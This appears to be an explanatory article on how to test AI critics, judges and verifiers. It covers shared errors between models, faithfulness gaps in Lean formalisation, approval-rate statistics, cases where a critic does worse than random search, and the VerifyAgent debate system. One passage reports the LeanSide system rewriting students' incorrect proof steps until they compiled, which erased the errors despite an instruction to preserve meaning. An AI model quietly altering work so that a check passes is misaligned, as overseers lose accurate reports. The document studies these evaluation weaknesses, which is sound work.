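Suppose a critic checks answers to four-option questions by solving each question itself and approving the proposer's answer if the two match. Suppose it errs on half of the questions the proposer gets wrong. If it picks the same wrong option as the proposer in 60% of those shared errors, it approves 30% of the proposer's wrong answers. If it picked among the three wrong options at random, it would approve only about 17%.

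Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that models that look different may be converging.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the benchmark. Both leaderboards used questions from MMLU, whose answer key is sometimes wrong. When two models both give the true answer to such a question, they are counted as making the same mistake, and this would happen more often with accurate models. It could explain part of the trend, though probably not agreement as high as 60%.

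Studies of panels report similar overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges came from seven families, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. If added judges were equally correlated with the rest, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people on ambiguous sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that many people would accept.

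*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product data for online shops. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the same formula, two judges from one family are worth 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families are worth 1.5. A second judge from a different family is therefore a better choice, but it adds only about half as much as an independent judge would.

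### What outside evidence leaves unchecked

Each kind of outside evidence settles only part of a claim:

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | What it does on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and whether the tests ask for the right thing |
| Retrieving a source | Whether the source contains the quoted words | Whether the source is right and the claim follows from it |
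| A proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Whether that statement is the claim someone meant |
| An experiment | Whether a prediction held under the conditions tested | Other conditions, and whether the measurement fits the claim |

Kadaboina proposes a standard record for such checks. For a quotation, the record holds the source's address, the exact words and a digital fingerprint of the document. An auditor can fetch the document again and confirm that it hasn't changed and that it contains those words. If an insurer's system cites a pricing rule, the check shows that the rule exists and contains the quoted words. It doesn't show that the rule is fair, and it can't detect a false document that someone placed at the address.

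A critic can also fail to use evidence it already has. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, gave models ten passages and asked questions that required combining facts from several passages. When the models checked their own reasoning step by step, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. When a separate critic checked each step, average accuracy was 8.8 points higher than with the best alternative. Every method had the same passages, so the gain came from the critic, which the researchers had trained on 11,500 examples of valid and invalid steps.

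Even a program that compares answers can be wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested programs that grade maths answers on variants of the reference answer that were equivalent to it by construction. One program rejected half of the variants in the largest group. Across the programs, 16% of answers that were off by one passed as correct.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Before a proof checker such as Lean can test a claim, someone has to translate the claim into the checker's language. Suppose the claim is that infinitely many primes p have a partner p + 2 that is also prime. If a model translates this as "some prime p has a partner p + 2 that is also prime", then the example p = 3 is enough to prove it. Lean will correctly accept that proof, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many such primes.

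Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, built a set of 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, some with a deliberate change of meaning, such as a dropped condition. Checking that the formal statement was valid Lean code caught 41.2% of the changed statements, and a model judge caught 63.3%. Their own method lists consequences that the claim should or shouldn't have, then uses Lean to test which of them follow from the formal statement. It caught 89.6% of the changed statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model still writes and translates the consequences, so it could misread the claim the same way both times.

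Translation can also remove the error that a check is meant to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts found that the translation had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the cause was a small error, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean couldn't compile the step as written, so the system revised it until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong.

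In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a person took seven formal statements that had compiled and compared them with the published results they were meant to express. Four were faithful. Of the other three, one left its central definition unfinished, one covered only one direction of an equivalence, and one made the probability in the statement trivial.

### A test in six steps

Since neither a different model nor an outside check guarantees a reliable verdict, a pipeline needs testing as a whole:

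1. Collect claims with known labels, including planted errors and errors the proposer made by itself.
2. Measure how often the critic approves right claims and how often it approves wrong ones.
3. Measure the judge's verdicts without the critic.
4. Run the pipeline without a critic, and compare it with a vote over separate answers that costs the same.
5. Read transcripts to see whether the critic really checked anything.
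6. Repeat the test whenever a model or prompt changes.

Planted errors and the proposer's own errors need separate scores, because models find planted ones more easily. A test with few wrong claims gives only a rough estimate of how often the critic approves them. If a critic rejects all of 59 wrong claims, the tester can be 95% confident that it approves fewer than 5% of similar claims. If it rejects all of only ten, the rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

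Testing a pipeline also requires that the claims labelled "right" are actually right. Kadaboina gave the panel of Claude models supposedly clean programs from two collections of exercises, and the panel rejected 5% of the programs from the first and 41.7% from the second. Some programs in the second collection had real bugs that the collection's own tests missed. If every one of these rejections is counted as a false alarm, a rejection by this panel has a likelihood ratio of 20 on the first collection and 2.3 on the second. Kadaboina had chosen the prompts using some of the same programs, which may explain part of the gap.

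The two approval rates matter for more than the likelihood ratio. They also let the tester estimate how many claims are right in a new, unlabelled set. If the critic approves a share a of right claims, a share b of wrong ones and a share p of the new set, then the share of the new set that is right is

(p − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it approves 60% of a new set of answers, only 50% of that set is right. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this estimate of the share of right answers becomes unstable when the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers are close. If those rates differ by only 10 points, a two-point error in the new set's approval rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

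Failed and unreadable reviews should count as neither approvals nor rejections.

In the third step, the tester compares three sets of verdicts: the judge's alone, the critic's alone, and the judge's after reading the critic. If the judge's verdicts after reading the critic are exactly as accurate as the critic's alone, the judge may be copying the critic. The tester can check this directly by giving the judge some deliberately false critiques, both objections to right claims and endorsements of wrong ones. A judge that checks the critiques should reject many of these.

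### When no critic is better

A control without a critic is necessary because a critic can make a system worse. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, tested this on choosing a good prediction model for a table of data. (This is not the Du who introduced peer debate.) For each dataset, they trained and scored 96 candidate configurations in advance. In each of eight rounds, a language model saw the scores so far, gave its assessment and picked the next configuration to try. The system kept the best one. In the control, the system picked eight configurations at random.

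The table shows the difference in final score between the model's picks and random picks. The score is the AUROC (0.5 is guessing), and a negative number means that random picks did better:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.245 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Electricity | −0.072 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| JM1 | −0.080 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
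| KC1 | −0.028 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| Bank marketing | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Credit-G | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

The smallest model did worse than random picks on five of these six datasets and on seven of the eight in the main experiment. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also did worse than random picks on five of the six. Since a larger model wasn't always better, the test is worth repeating after an upgrade.

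The small differences are probably noise. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.012 on Electricity, although picking the configuration with the best validation score would have gained only 0.008. Random search already scored so close to the best possible that a critic was able to lower the score far more than raise it. With 250 configurations and 20 rounds, the smallest model's losses almost disappeared on the three datasets Du and colleagues tried.

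They explain the losses by the kind of error a critic makes. Random mistakes cost almost nothing in this system, because a bad pick can't displace the best one so far. Repeatedly steering the search towards bad configurations wastes rounds. In their model, a critic picks the best of m random configurations with probability q, makes a useless pick with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. T rounds with this critic are then worth, on average,

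T × (1 + q(m − 1) − β)

random picks, so the critic can help only if q(m − 1) is larger than β. With q = 20%, m = 3 and β = 50%, eight rounds are worth 7.2 random ones. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. If half of all configurations are good, a critic with q = 30%, m = 3 and β = 30% meets it easily. But it finds a good one in only 46% of rounds (0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5), and random picks do so in 50%.

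However, the experiment doesn't show that the criticism caused the harm. A single call to the language model both criticised the earlier results and chose the next configuration, and the control removed both, so the experiment compares a model's choices with random ones. Testing the effect of the criticism would require the same model to choose with and without a critique. In most pipelines, that comparison is easy to run by deleting the critic and leaving the rest unchanged.

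A simple rule prevented most of the damage. Whenever a pick failed to improve on the best score, the system ignored the critic and made its next pick at random. With this rule, the average difference from random search across six datasets rose from −0.0054 to +0.0005.

The control without a critic also needs the same token budget. Song matched only the number of reviews, because the records for most reviewers didn't include token counts.

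### Reading transcripts and testing again

Scores can't show whether a critic found the right fault, so someone should also read the transcripts. The reader should look for a step that could have come out against the claim, such as a test whose expected output the critic derived from the problem itself. Ideally, the reader doesn't know whether the claim was right, because knowing makes a correct verdict look well reasoned. A few dozen transcripts are enough to reveal a common failure, but not to measure a rare one.

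A pipeline needs a new test when its proposer changes, even if the critic stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends against assuming that error rates measured on one model's answers apply to another's. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to mark other models' answers against its own. These judges gave weaker models too much credit, because the judges shared some of those models' mistakes. They gave stronger models too little, because they couldn't recognise a right answer to a question they had got wrong themselves. A critic that looked reliable can therefore start rejecting correct answers after the proposer improves.

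### VerifyAgent, a proposed remedy

*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, a system that combines several of these ideas to check research hypotheses against published papers. An Advocate looks for support, a Skeptic looks for weaknesses without seeing the Advocate's work, and an Arbitrator marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. Every supported claim must come with a quotation from a paper's abstract. The debate stops when fewer than 10% of the claims change status or confidence from one round to the next.

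The same model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, played all the roles. Eze tested the system on 40 hypotheses but had no ground truth for them, and so couldn't measure how often its verdicts were right.

Eze reports instead that the Advocate and Skeptic made less similar arguments than two debaters with matching prompts (similarity 0.852 against 0.918). But the system is built to produce this result, because it runs both roles again and forbids them to repeat each other's points whenever similarity exceeds 0.85. The average was still above that limit. VerifyAgent also marked more claims as contested than the ordinary debate did (22.0% against 15.4%), but a single self-critic marked 20.1%.

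An automatic audit flagged 21.7% of VerifyAgent's evidence as unsupported, compared with 25.9% for the self-critic, which could easily be chance (p = 0.61).

The experiment did not really test the stopping rule. Between rounds, the system asks the researcher for clarification, but in the experiment the reply was always that there was no further context. In 36 of 40 runs nothing changed and the debate stopped after one round. The system used 8.28 model calls on average, compared with 8 for a system that always stops after one round. In 77.5% of the runs it stopped with more than 30% of the claims unresolved. The rule also ignores claims that a round adds, removes or rewords, so a debate can appear settled while its content is still changing.

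The quotations are the most useful part, because a person can check them. Eze could test whether the roles help by running the system on hypotheses that later research has settled, mixed with false versions of them, and by using a different model as the Skeptic in some runs.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Critics are most needed for claims that nobody can label. Kadaboina points out that this leads to a regress, because better labels require either better tests, which were missing in the first place, or a stronger judge, which also needs testing.

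Some errors can be detected without labels. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used maths problems with exactly one answer and had a system try to prove two different answers to each. If Lean accepted both proofs, the formal statement couldn't match the problem. The test found such mismatches in 5.4% of the statements that three open models had written, and in 1.8% of the problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. When told that both answers had passed, two model judges changed 17 of their verdicts to unfaithful.

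A critic can be tested the same way, by giving it pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, with each claim in a separate session. If it approves both claims in 12 of 100 pairs, it has approved at least 12 of the 100 false claims, whichever those are. The actual number may be much higher, since a critic can also approve the false claim and reject the true one. The test can therefore show that a critic is unreliable, but not that it is accurate.

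People can also label a random sample. If experts examine 60 approved claims and find six wrong, about 10% of the approvals are wrong, at least for that mix of claims. They also need to sample the rejections to learn how often the critic rejects correct claims. In *M2F* (2026), which describes the translation of whole textbooks into Lean, a human expert compared every theorem used for testing with its source. The researchers let model reviewers help sort the statements but not approve them, because those reviewers may share the translator's mistakes. The audit of the textbooks led to no corrections, and the researchers kept no record for each statement in its early stages, so an outsider can't tell how strict it was.

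When even experts can't decide whether a claim is true, a pipeline can still test the parts that have outside evidence, such as a calculation or a quotation, and list the rest as unchecked. Kadaboina's format has a separate outcome, "unverifiable", for this case. Recording it prevents a claim that nobody could check from reaching the next stage as approved.
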